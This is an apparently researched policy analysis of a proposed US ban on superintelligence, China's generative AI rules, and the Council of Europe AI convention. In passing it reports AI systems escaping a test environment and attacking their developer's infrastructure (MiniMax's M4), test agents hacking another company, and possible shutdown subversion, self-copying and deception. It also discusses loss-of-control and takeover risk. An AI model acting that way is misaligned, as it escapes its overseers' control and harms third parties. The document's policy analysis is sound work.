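"Human cognitive performance" could mean the performance of a typical adult or of the best expert. Suppose the department draws up a list of 100 mental tasks, and a model beats the typical adult at 80 of them but the best expert at only 30. The model is superintelligent, and therefore illegal, if the comparison is with the typical adult, but not if it is with the expert. The Statement on Superintelligence avoided this problem by describing AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all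 cognitive tasks.

The sponsors' summary of September 3 was broader than the bill. It covered any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains, or that someone could easily modify to do so, which is close to common definitions of artificial general intelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that on the same day OpenAI released its model Astra, which the company's president, Greg Brockman, said might qualify as artificial general intelligence. Under the summary's wording, Astra might already have been illegal when it was released. The bill sets a higher threshold by requiring a system to exceed human performance, and to do so in most domains.

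The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #64* describes a framework by Dan Hendrycks, Yoshua Bengio and others that measures how far an AI system is from human-level cognition. It scores separate abilities, such as memory and reasoning, and adds up the results. A regulator could adopt something similar, but a ban on superintelligence would need a scale that extends well past the human level.

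The second part of the definition is even harder to test, because nobody can let a system try to disempower humanity to see whether it succeeds. An evaluator would have to infer the ability from lesser ones, such as hacking or persuasion.

Congress used to leave gaps like these to agencies. In 2024 the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision ended the rule that courts should defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Aspen Digital's *Defining Technologies of our Time* (2026) concludes that legislators now have to get their definitions right in the statute itself. This slightly overstates the change, since Congress can still expressly authorize an agency to set a standard. It probably should do so for superintelligence, because no fixed list of tasks would stay useful for long.

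### A coding agent and the precursors

The table compares a coding agent like those leading companies sold in 2026, which can work alone for hours, against six criteria. Five are listed precursors that Reason and Roll Call describe. The sixth is the ability to subvert shutdown commands, which the sponsors' first announcement named as a reason to ban a system.

| Characteristic | What the agent can do | Does it match? |
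|---|---|---|
| Automating or greatly accelerating AI research | Write training code and run experiments | Almost certainly |
| Hacking into computers | Find and exploit weaknesses, as OpenAI's test agents did in July | Yes, for the strongest agents |
| Helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | Explain much of the science, though it usually refuses dangerous requests | Depends on whether its safeguards count |
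| Deceiving humans | Write a convincing lie when a user asks for one | Yes, unless the deception has to be the agent's own idea |
| Modifying its own functions | Write new tools and instructions for itself, but not normally change its weights | Depends on what a "function" is |
| Subverting shutdown commands | Perhaps disable a stop command on a computer it controls | Possibly |

The agent would probably be illegal, because matching one of the listed precursors is enough. This is the main argument in Reason, and the sponsors' press release supports it by stating that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI." Schlangen concedes that lawyers could debate whether METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing at about twice its earlier rate amounts to "greatly" accelerating research. But the bill also covers a capacity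 to "automate" research and sets no minimum amount.

The rest of the bill suggests a narrower reading. The sponsors plan to issue charters and approve advanced systems, and there would be little to approve if every frontier model were already illegal. A judge would try to reconcile the two parts, perhaps by limiting the precursors to abilities well beyond today's. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. His remarks answer the charge that he wants to stop AI altogether, but they don't specify which coding agents are legal.

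The department's power to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities suggests another answer, that a company could keep a system after making it safe. This would be difficult with coding agents because finding a weakness to fix it takes mostly the same skill as finding one to break in, so removing the ability to break in would damage the ability to fix weaknesses. Lawmakers had the opposite problem with the 1994 federal assault weapons ban, which identified some guns by features such as bayonet mounts. Manufacturers left those features off and sold very similar rifles.

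### Reckless violations and fair notice

Reason also objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In criminal law, people are usually reckless if they know of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and ignore it. An executive who approved a model's use after reading a test report on its hacking ability might be reckless without wanting to build a superintelligence. A shopkeeper who downloaded an open-weight model to repair a website probably would not be reckless, but would still possess a forbidden system.

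Recklessness is a sensible standard for this danger. Hardly anyone intends to lose control of an AI system, so a law limited to intentional violations would almost never apply. But combining recklessness with the vague phrase "could lead to" makes the law's scope unclear. More memory or better planning could also lead to superintelligence, and a researcher would have to guess whether a court would see it that way.

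The Constitution requires criminal laws to give people fair notice of what is illegal. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that covered crimes involving "a serious potential risk of physical injury", because judges could not apply it consistently. Deciding what could lead to a superintelligence is even harder, because judges are familiar with injuries but nobody has seen a superintelligence. This vagueness is the bill's most serious defect for civil liberties, and Congress could reduce it by making the list of six abilities exhaustive and defining each ability with a test.

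### Why supporters want to act early

A law can ban something that doesn't exist yet. Britain banned human reproductive cloning in 2001, although nobody had cloned a person. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, an essay against a proposed treaty, has the subtitle "You can't ban something that doesn't exist", which is wrong as a general claim about law. But it was clear what a cloned human would be, whereas the line between a very capable AI system and a superintelligence is unclear.

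Supporters reply that waiting for a clear line would defeat the ban's purpose. If a superintelligence escaped human control, there might be nobody able to enforce the ban, so a useful law has to forbid some step before superintelligence exists.

Another argument is that delay could make a ban harder to enforce. *Why a research ban?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, points out that a single 2017 paper made today's language models practical by describing an algorithm that suited specialized commercial chips. If another breakthrough let people train powerful AI on ordinary computers, governments would need much more intrusive measures, and those would fail sooner. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore also want to stop research on better algorithms. The bill, which forbids systems but not ideas, is milder.

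The sponsors say they are only making AI companies keep their promises. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, quotes Meta's promise to "stop development" and OpenAI's to "halt further development" if their systems became too dangerous and the companies lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. But each promise lets the company judge when its systems are too dangerous, and the bill would take that decision away from it.

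These are good reasons for an early trigger, but they do not show that it should cover systems already in wide use. Whether it should depends partly on when full automation is likely to arrive. If Erdil's median date of 2040 is right, banning today's coding agents would sacrifice large benefits for little gain for years. If the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, today's agents may be only a generation or two away from dangerous systems, and it would be hard to avoid banning some of them.

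### A ban on recursive self-improvement alone

In November 2026, Casar began to promote a smaller bill on recursive self-improvement (RSI). He posted "Ban RSI" on X, and in a podcast interview released on November 11 he said a "skinny bill" was "a really important priority" for the new Congress. He thought it might attract Republicans. Unlike the ban on superintelligence, it would be temporary, applying until people had better control of the situation.

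Representative Ro Khanna of California proposed a similar measure in September. His Human Control Over AI Act would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards existed, with criminal penalties for violations, according to *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026). *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (Common Dreams, 2026) describes the temporary ban as one part of a comprehensive bill on the AI industry.

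A narrower ban would not have to define superintelligence or cover the precursors that have little to do with AI research. It would still have to define recursive self-improvement. When asked how his ban would work, Casar pointed to the larger bill, but according to Reason, that bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it.

The definition matters because companies already use AI in their research to very different degrees. An engineer may ask a chatbot to fix a bug in training code. An agent may propose and run experiments while people choose which results to use. In the most automated case, agents might design, train and approve their own successor without human review. A ban that covered the first case would outlaw ordinary programming tools, but a ban limited to the last might come too late.

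The larger bill would ban a system based on what it can do. California's SB 27 instead restricts what a developer does with a model, and Casar could do the same. This would keep most existing products legal and give developers clearer notice of what was banned. But someone would have to inspect the company's computers to see what its agents were doing, whereas evaluators can test a model's abilities directly.

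### Little for people harmed now

None of the bill's main provisions deals with sexual deepfakes, false voting information or chatbots that encourage suicide. The precursor about deceiving humans might cover a system that commits fraud, but the sponsors included deception as a sign of approaching superintelligence, and victims would get no compensation.

The pause would not help much either. If courts read the precursors narrowly, today's chatbots would stay on the market with their present faults, and companies would have to wait to train safer replacements above the threshold. If courts read the precursors broadly, many chatbots would disappear, but image generators too weak to show any precursor would remain. The department is more promising, since its rules and charters could in principle include protections for children. But its listed tasks concern dangerous capabilities, so if Congress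 wanted inspectors to spend time on companion chatbots, it would have to state that clearly.

Sanders, who sponsored the strictest bill on superintelligence, has put several present concerns into separate bills. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) summarizes his March proposal, which would require that new data centers not raise people's electricity bills or harm the environment, and that local communities have the power to reject them. In June he proposed a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies to finance a sovereign wealth fund.

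### Prospects and opposition

ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026), an Associated Press report, said the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, which had struggled to agree even on milder rules. Trump described AI as a race the week the bill was introduced, and told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Some companies object to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would direct the new department to work with the State Department on an agreement, but the pause would not depend on reaching one.

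Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly, and that people should not gamble on it. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, considered an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the present course. These endorsements carry some weight because the signers work in the industry the bill would halt, but a few endorsements are little evidence of what most of their colleagues think.

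The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that generally opposes restrictive technology regulation, responded to the September 3 announcement by calling a ban on advances in AI "a profound mistake". ITIF (2026) cited the chance of faster medical research, higher productivity and lower costs for families. The foundation treated a ban on superintelligence as a ban on AI progress generally. That was unfair to the sponsors' stated aim, but the precursor clause makes it a reasonable description of what the bill might do. Specialized systems for predicting protein shapes use far less than 10^25 operations and would escape the pause, while a general model that helped with many kinds of research might not.

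Some people who share the sponsors' fears also withheld full support for the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar but said in September that "a more measured approach is necessary". In November his organization joined the nonprofits' lawsuit in California, which seeks a halt at least as drastic as the bill's pause.

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a similar bill drafted by the nonprofit ControlAI. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that private members' bills like this one very rarely become law. The American bill will expire when the present Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless both chambers pass it first. Sanders and Casar could reintroduce it in the next Congress, where Casar hopes to find Republican votes for the smaller ban.

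## China's rules on generative AI and loss of control

China already requires public chatbots to go through a government review before release, as several bills in the US Congress would. But the review mainly concerns what the chatbot writes, and most of the Chinese texts that discuss loss of control are only guidance. China has no general AI statute. Instead, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, and other agencies jointly issue short rules for particular services. These rules build on older laws about networks, data and personal information.

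### The binding rules

| Text | In force since | Main duties | Enforcers | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures on generative AI services | August 15, 2023 | Lawful content and training data; security assessment; algorithm filing | CAC and six other agencies | Those of other laws; otherwise warnings and, in serious cases, suspension of the service |
| Labeling Measures, with a mandatory technical standard | September 1, 2025 | Visible labels on content, and hidden ones in the file | CAC and three other agencies | Those of other laws |
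| Cybersecurity Law, as amended | January 1, 2026 | Secure networks; stop banned content | CAC, police and others | Up to 10 million yuan for a company and 1 million for a responsible individual |
| Interim Measures on human-like chatbots | July 15, 2026 | Protect minors; limit emotional dependence | CAC and four other agencies | Mainly those of other laws |

China's later rules follow the model of the 2023 Measures, which AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* reproduces in English. Article 4 requires providers to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites people to subvert state power. It also bans obscene content and protects people's likeness, reputation and health, so a service that undressed women in images on request, as Grok did, would violate it on more than one ground.

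Article 4 also requires providers to take effective steps to make their output more accurate and reliable. California's statutes lack this duty, and the EU's AI Act imposes it on high-risk systems but not on general chatbots. The April 2023 draft had required content to be true and accurate, which no language model can guarantee. Under the final text, one wrong registration deadline would probably not be a violation, but ignoring a known pattern of errors might be.

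Providers must use training data from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and have consent or another legal basis for using personal information. Article 9 holds them responsible, as producers of online content, for what their service generates. In the United States, OpenAI is still arguing in *Raine* that Section 230 shields it from such responsibility.

The labeling rules cover text as well as images, audio and video, whereas California's labeling law leaves text out. A visible label tells the reader that AI produced the content, and a hidden label in the file's metadata identifies the provider. Online platforms have to check for the hidden label. A mandatory national standard sets out the detailed specifications, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*.

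The rules on human-like chatbots cover public services that simulate a human personality and interact with users emotionally. The December 2025 draft would have required a person to take over the conversation when a user clearly announced a plan to commit suicide. The final version is softer overall but stricter on child protection, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* in AI Safety in China, the newsletter of the Beijing social enterprise Concordia AI. The final rules forbid virtual partners for minors, which would rule out a chatbot like the one that Megan Garcia says drew her son into a romantic relationship.

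The amended Cybersecurity Law put AI into a national statute on security for the first time. Library of Congress' *China* (2026) explains that a new Article 20 affirms state support for developing AI, and that other amendments raised the fines for neglecting cybersecurity. However, AI Safety in China found that Article 20 creates no new binding obligations for AI developers and does not directly address specific risks, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks.

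Mondaq puts the new maximum fine at 10 million yuan, or about $1.4 million. That is close to California's $1 million per violation under SB 53 but far less than the EU's 3% of worldwide turnover. For a large company, the power to suspend its service is a greater threat than the fine.

Victims can also sue, but Chinese courts do not hold software providers strictly liable for what a generative system produces. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, describes an opinion of the Supreme People's Court under which a provider is liable only if it was at fault. The court's official commentary adds that the more autonomous a system is, the greater the duty of care its developers and providers have relative to users, and it applies a harsher standard to robots. A family like the Raines would therefore have a harder case in China than under the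 EU's strict liability rules.

### One chatbot's route to release

If a Shanghai company trained the 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier calculation and wanted to offer it to the Chinese public as a chatbot, Article 17 of the 2023 Measures would require a security assessment and an algorithm filing. These requirements apply to any service that can influence public opinion or mobilize people, and a general chatbot can do both. The figures below come from a technical document of February 2024, which a national standard has built on since November 2025. The standard is formally a recommendation, but companies follow such documents because the regulator expects them to.

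1. The company samples each source of training data before collecting from it. If more than 5% of the sample is illegal or harmful, it may not use the source.
2. Its staff check at least 4,000 random items from the finished collection, and 96% must be acceptable.
3. They put at least 1,000 test questions to the model, and 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The questions cover 31 risks, including subversion, discrimination, breaches of privacy and inaccuracy.
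4. They put to it at least 300 questions that it ought to refuse, and it must refuse 95% of them. It may refuse no more than 5% of another 300 that it ought to answer. Some of these concern China's political system and history, so a chatbot that avoids politics altogether would fail.
5. The company submits its results to the provincial office of the CAC, which can run its own tests before the national office completes the filing.
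6. It enters the algorithm in a separate public registry, with a self-assessment, at the latest ten working days after launch.
7. It launches the chatbot with labels, a complaints channel and its filing number on display. If the chatbot later produces illegal content, the company must stop it, correct the model and report the matter to the authorities.

Although this is formally a filing rather than a license, a company cannot lawfully open such a chatbot to the public until the CAC has accepted the filing. The CAC had accepted filings for 302 services by the end of 2024. An app that only calls an already approved model goes through a simpler local registration.

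The rules have no compute threshold, so a small model with a large audience needs the full review. A developer can use even the most powerful model in the country without any review, as long as no one else uses it.

### Loss of control in official guidance

The February 2024 document mentions long-term risk. It tells providers to be cautious about AI that may be able to deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for AI helping with malware or with biological or chemical weapons. But it sets no pass rate for any of these dangers, so a company can meet every numerical target without measuring them.

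The most complete official account of loss of control is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, writes under the CAC's guidance. The first version, in 2024, already included the possibility that AI would seek power and escape human control. Version 2.0, in September 2025, made preventing loss of control a guiding principle. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) saw in Version 2.0 a growing concern about both loss of control and the abuse of open-source models, alongside the Communist Party's continuing focus on information content. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory called the change a "major leap" in the logic of governance (China Daily, 2025).

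TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) replaced the previous version in September. Its preface warns that AI has begun to show signs of recursive self-improvement and may develop beyond people's ability to foresee and control it. The EU's AI Act touches on recursive self-improvement only in a recital, and California's SB 53 does not mention it. The new framework also has safety guidelines for research and development, and a separate scheme for managing the risks of agents.

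None of this binds companies. Kwan Yee Ng's *AI Policy in China* sorts Chinese policy into layers that run from binding regulations to voluntary standards, and the Framework belongs at the voluntary end. It can still influence the law, because its drafters work closely with the regulator. According to 央视新闻's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster, the intended system combines companies' own assessments, third-party verification, and spot checks by regulators. In the same report, Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC, which reviews the chatbots, said that China still urgently needed regular professional testing of safety guardrails.

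Official concern has grown quickly. Another issue of AI Safety in China reported that in late 2025 a major state-affiliated think tank treated loss of control over human-level AI as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. By September 2026, the newsletter was reporting that the CAC itself had raised the danger.

### Models before release

The 2023 Measures exclude companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. According to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*, the draft on human-like chatbots also excluded internal use. A superhuman AI researcher that worked only on its owner's next model would fall outside both.

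On March 20, 2026, several Chinese agencies issued binding measures on ethical review that might apply to loss-of-control risks. According to Latham & Watkins, organizations whose AI activities may pose ethical risks must set up ethics committees to review the work, and outside experts must also review some high-risk activities that affect human behavior, emotions or health. These duties depend on the activity, so they can apply to research that never becomes a product. But the committee belongs to the organization it reviews, and the outside review may not cover an AI system that designs other AI systems, because such a system does not obviously affect anyone's emotions or health.

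The Cybersecurity Law applies to a company's network whether or not the public uses it. Under reporting rules in force since November 2025, most companies have four hours to tell the provincial CAC about a serious incident. If a Chinese developer's test agents attacked another company as OpenAI's attacked Hugging Face, these rules could require a report far sooner than the EU's five-day deadline or California's 15-day deadline. But the rules grade incidents mainly by damage, such as the number of people whose data leaked, so they may not cover a dangerous ability that a developer discovers in its own tests before it causes any damage.

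Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, reports that the Chinese developer MiniMax found such abilities in its new model, M4. The company found that M4 could combine software weaknesses to escape a test environment and attack MiniMax's own infrastructure, and could break modern encryption schemes that nobody had publicly broken. MiniMax strengthened its defenses and removed some capabilities from the public version, which it will offer only to a limited group of research institutions in China. DeepSeek published a policy in early December with stricter safety requirements for releasing its most advanced models. Both companies presented these steps as their own decisions, and a less careful rival could pass the CAC's content tests without taking them.

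### The general AI law

In 2023, China's State Council announced that it would work toward a draft of a general AI law, according to DigiChina's *Forum* (2023). The plan then seemed to fade. The government's 2025 legislative program no longer named an AI Law, and Caixin's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First-Ever AI Clause* (2025) described a turn toward rules for particular sectors.

The plan returned in 2026, when the State Council promised in its program for the year to speed up "comprehensive" legislation on AI, as quoted in the 法治日报 (Legal Daily) interview *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法* (2026). The parliament was more cautious in its program, which asks the responsible bodies to research and draft legislation but sets no date for any debate. In IT之家's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026), a spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, again used the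 name "AI Law". On November 3 another official of the agency, Wang Ruomeng, promised faster work on a basic, comprehensive law, though Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) noted that no such national law existed yet.

In the Legal Daily interview, Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences defends waiting to pass a comprehensive AI law. He argues that narrow rules are better suited to AI's varied uses, and that a comprehensive law written too early might contain only empty principles. Curl and Rozenshtein expect many bills in the United States for much the same reasons, but Zhi sees the narrow rules as preparation for a unified law once conditions are right.

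Chinese scholars disagree about how much that law should contain. A group at Nanjing University has drafted a short law that sets out principles and leaves the details, which matter most for loss of control, to later regulations. Wang Ruomeng also promised safety standards covering AI's whole life cycle. If the law made those standards compulsory from training onwards, it would close the gap for unreleased models.

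### Approval before release or control of content

Advocates of licensing frontier models can cite China as proof that a state can review AI before public release. The CAC has a registry, provincial reviewers, a standard set of tests and several years of practice. The companies it reviews still produce the best open-weight models in the world, so the review has not stopped the industry from growing. The CAC could extend the review by adding tests for weapons assistance, hacking and evasion of oversight, and by rejecting the filing of any model that fails.

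The present tests would be a poor basis for this. A chatbot passes if it refuses 95% of 300 forbidden questions, so it can answer 15 and still pass. That may be tolerable for insults, but one usable answer about making a virus could be too many. The tests also measure how a model responds to direct requests, which is little guide to what it can do as an agent over several days. Finding out what M4 could do took skilled work inside the company, and a provincial office with a list of questions would probably have missed it.

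The review also comes too late, only at the end of development. The 2023 Measures do not govern a person abroad who downloads the model's weights and removes its safeguards. China introduced new export controls on AI in 2026, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* concluded that they would not end open-weight releases.

Critics see the system mainly as censorship. Yaqiu Wang (2026), in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, argues that the Party has embedded its control of information in Chinese models, and that these controls spread as other countries adopt the models. The tests fit this criticism, because a company must show that its chatbot gives acceptable answers about politics but not that people can shut it down. IAPP likewise finds that the earlier rules focused on content, algorithms and data and gave little guidance on autonomous agents.

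Concordia AI's own monitoring is consistent with that view. In May 2026 it found that safeguards against misuse were improving across frontier models while safety against loss of control stagnated. Pressure from Chinese rules to make models refuse harmful requests could produce this pattern, but it might also appear without those rules, since developers everywhere find it easier to train models to refuse than to obey reliably.

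"Content control" is too narrow a label for China's generative AI rules, because those on minors and synthetic images protect people from injuries that American courts are now hearing cases about. On loss of control, however, critics describe the current law more accurately than admirers do. China has set up the administrative part of a licensing system but has not yet written the technical part. The power to withhold approval would also be more dangerous there than in a country with independent courts, because the agency that judges whether a model's answers are politically acceptable would also judge whether the model is safe.

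### Duties that other countries could recognize

Under mutual recognition, regulators accept a foreign test or certificate as proof that a company has met their own rules. Hidden labels are the best candidate because China, the EU and California all want generators to mark synthetic images, audio and video so that software can detect them. If these regulators agreed on a format, a company that marked a picture in Shanghai would not have to mark it again for Paris or Los Angeles. The regulators would also have to settle how much the mark may reveal, because a Chinese label can carry a reference number for the individual item, which might help the authorities trace whoever made it.

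China's rules on human-like chatbots share some aims with California's SB 243, such as protecting minors. But California leaves enforcement to lawsuits by injured users, so it issues no certificate of compliance that a Chinese regulator could accept.

The security assessment differs in substance from the EU's evaluation of models with systemic risk. The AI Office could not treat a test of socialist values as evidence about loss of control, and the CAC would not accept an EU safety report that ignored political content. Regulators might find it easier to share individual tests than whole assessments. Whether a model can help someone make a pathogen is the same question in China and the EU, so laboratories could compare methods for testing it without agreeing about speech.

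DeepSeek's new policy looks much like the safety framework that SB 53 requires large developers to publish. California could treat it as useful evidence, but recognition normally requires a legal duty on both sides, and DeepSeek can withdraw its policy at any time. The Western statutes also leave little room for recognition. The EU's AI Act lets foreign bodies assess high-risk systems if their country has an agreement with the EU, but has no equivalent provision for frontier models. SB 53 lets California accept a comparable federal incident-reporting rule, but doesn't provide for accepting a foreign one.

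## The Council of Europe's convention on AI

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (Council of Europe, 2024) is the first binding international treaty on AI. It opened for signature on September 5, 2024. The Council of Europe is an organization of 46 states, separate from the European Union and best known for the European Court of Human Rights. The convention deals mainly with harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination and unlawful surveillance, and does not mention superintelligence or loss of control.

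The convention is not yet in force. The Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*) lists 21 signatories: 15 member states of the Council, the EU, Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. A signature alone does not oblige a state to carry out a treaty, and only the EU has ratified this one, on May 15, 2026. The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, including at least three from member states. The EU is not a member state, so at least three of the four remaining ratifications must come from member states. If all four arrived in mid-December 2026, the convention would enter into force on April 1, 2027.

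A Council of Europe leaflet counts all the G7 countries as signatories, although France, Germany and Italy appear only through the EU. China took no part in the negotiations. It could join after the convention enters into force, but only if every existing party agreed.

### Principles, remedies and risk assessment

The convention imposes duties on states, which must regulate public bodies and, to some extent, companies. It sets out seven principles: human dignity and individual autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability, and safe innovation. The Council of Europe (2024) states in its explanatory report that these duties and principles are not meant to create new human rights. Each state applies to AI the obligations it already has.

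The duties on remedies are more concrete. Suppose a government agency denies a woman a disability benefit, largely on the advice of an AI system. Under Article 14, the state must ensure that the agency has documented the system, that she can get enough information to contest the decision, and that she can complain to an authority. Article 15 requires procedural safeguards, which should include human review, according to the explanatory report. These duties apply only to systems that significantly affect human rights, and each state decides what is significant.

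Article 16 requires states to have measures for identifying, assessing, preventing and reducing risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The measures must continue throughout an AI system's life, reflect how severe and likely the harm is, and require testing before first use "where appropriate". The convention does not set a passing standard, deadlines or fines.

In principle, these provisions cover most of the present harms. Grok's images violated people's dignity and privacy, and states must take account of children's particular vulnerabilities. Article 5 requires measures that seek to protect democratic processes, which could include action against false voting information. But a voter in Michigan could not use the article to sue a chatbot's developer, even if the United States ratified the treaty.

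### Companies and exemptions

States must apply the convention to public authorities and to companies working on their behalf. Under Article 3, a state can either apply the convention's principles and duties to all other companies or take "other appropriate measures" against the risks. It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and may change it later. The explanatory report says that other measures can include voluntary ones and need not involve new legislation.

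Norway has chosen to apply the principles and duties to companies. The EU will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine has chosen other measures. The database contains no declaration from the United States. If it ratified the convention, it could try to present the White House Accord, with its voluntary commitments, as an appropriate measure.

The convention excludes national defense entirely. States also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, though these must still comply with international law. A third exemption covers research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

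### What changed in the negotiations

Eleven non-European states, including the United States, Canada and Japan, took part in the talks at the Council's invitation. Much of the draft that the Council of Europe (2023) published that December is in square brackets, which usually mark text that negotiators have not agreed on. The table therefore compares proposals with the outcome.

| Subject | December 2023 draft | Final treaty |
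|---|---|---|
| Companies | One option covered them on the same terms as public bodies | Each state chooses how to cover them |
| National security | Three of four options limited the exemption to "essential" interests | The exemption covers national security interests generally |
| Moratoria and bans | States must create mechanisms for them | States must assess whether they are needed |
| Whistleblowers | States must protect them | No provision |
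| Health | States must take measures to preserve it | A mention in the preamble |
| Reservations | None allowed | One allowed, for federal states |

The draft does not attribute positions to particular states, but news reports at the time named the United States as the main advocate of leaving companies out. Stoyanova's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* also attributes the treatment of public and private actors to the context of the negotiations. PACE, the Council's parliamentary assembly, had always wanted the treaty to cover private actors. CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* quotes the assembly's regret that the result "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors".

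Statewatch's *Council of Europe convention on artificial intelligence* reports that the drafters excluded civil society groups "at the behest of the USA". The Council of Europe, however, says that 68 representatives of civil society and industry took part as observers. Both accounts could be true if the groups attended the main sessions but not the smaller meetings where states worked on the wording.

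The reservation for federal states suits the United States particularly well. Where a provision falls within the powers of US states, the federal government would only have to inform them of it and encourage them to act. That would be awkward for the Trump administration, which has tried to get rid of state AI laws.

### Wide membership or strong duties

The case for keeping the United States involved is that most of the leading AI developers are there. A strict treaty among countries with few of them would have little effect on frontier models. A weak framework can also be strengthened later. The 1985 convention on the ozone layer contained few firm duties, but two years later the Montreal Protocol set limits on ozone-depleting chemicals. The AI convention's preamble likewise allows for further agreements on specific issues.

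So far, though, the concessions have led only to an American signature, under President Biden. President Trump's opposition to global control of AI makes ratification unlikely soon. Giving states a choice over how to cover companies did limited damage, because states that wanted stronger duties, such as Norway, could still accept them. Weakening the clause on bans and dropping whistleblower protection did more damage, because those changes lowered the minimum requirements for every party.

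Enforcement is weak for every party. A state must report on its measures within two years of joining and periodically after that, and a conference of the parties can make recommendations. States settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means, and they are not required to go to court. Lawyers at Bird & Bird, cited in Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights*, found "no strict enforcement criteria" and thought this could limit the treaty's impact. SecurityWeek quotes Francesca Fanucci of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, who found the principles so broad and "fraught with caveats" that she questioned whether they could be enforced effectively.

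The convention requires each state to have an independent body with adequate powers and resources to oversee compliance. In a country with strong courts and regulators, this body could matter more than the international conference.

### A superintelligence trained in private

If a company trained a superintelligence in its own data center and used it only to design further models, the convention's definition of an AI system would cover it. This is because the convention sets no compute threshold and the life cycle starts with planning and design. The system could also interfere with human rights and democracy if it escaped human control.

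The convention's effect depends on where the company is. In Norway, the convention's full duties could apply. In the EU, those duties would apply through the AI Act, which may not cover a model its owner never sells, so the convention would add little. In the United States, the government could rely on voluntary measures.

The company would then claim the research exemption. A test like the one in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face would probably not qualify, because it could interfere with other people's rights. A training run on an isolated network might qualify until something went wrong. Once the company's engineers began relying on the system for their work, a regulator could argue that it was "available for use", but it is unclear under the convention whether internal use counts. If the government took over the project for national defense, the convention would no longer apply.

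Article 16 requires each state to assess the need for "a moratorium or ban or other appropriate measures" on certain *uses* of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, but it would not require anyone to stop the project. A state could conclude that training a system is not a use, or that this use is compatible. It could also decide that a ban is not needed. The explanatory report advises states to consider bans only for unacceptable risks, and to look first at ways of reducing the risk.

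The convention's explanatory report tells states to consider whether harm is reversible, which favors strict precautions against losing control of a superintelligence. It also says that human oversight should, where appropriate, include constraints that "cannot be overridden by the system itself". This is the closest the convention's official documents come to addressing loss of control, but the passage concerns decisions that affect people's rights, and the report is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty.

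Article 25 may be the most useful provision. It requires states to exchange relevant information about significant risks, including those that arise in research and in private companies, and the research exemption expressly preserves this duty. If a government learned that an unreleased model had copied itself to another server, it would have reason to warn the other parties. But the duty applies only "as appropriate", and the convention gives governments no power to inspect a laboratory. A later protocol could add inspections, which proposals for a treaty to halt superintelligence include.

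### Whether states already have a duty to regulate

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) note that the Council of Europe's convention does not specifically address the risk that AI causes human extinction. But they argue that international law already requires states to reduce this risk, even without a new treaty.

1. Human rights law protects the right to life. It forbids states to kill arbitrarily and also gives them a positive duty to protect people from threats to life.
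2. This positive duty extends to threats that come from private companies or from something that is not human, so an AI system does not escape it.
3. Nobody knows how likely AI is to cause extinction, but experts generally agree that the chance is not zero. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.
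4. Under the precautionary principle, scientific uncertainty is no excuse for postponing action when delay could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
5. The principle is a general principle of international law, so it binds states even without a treaty on AI.
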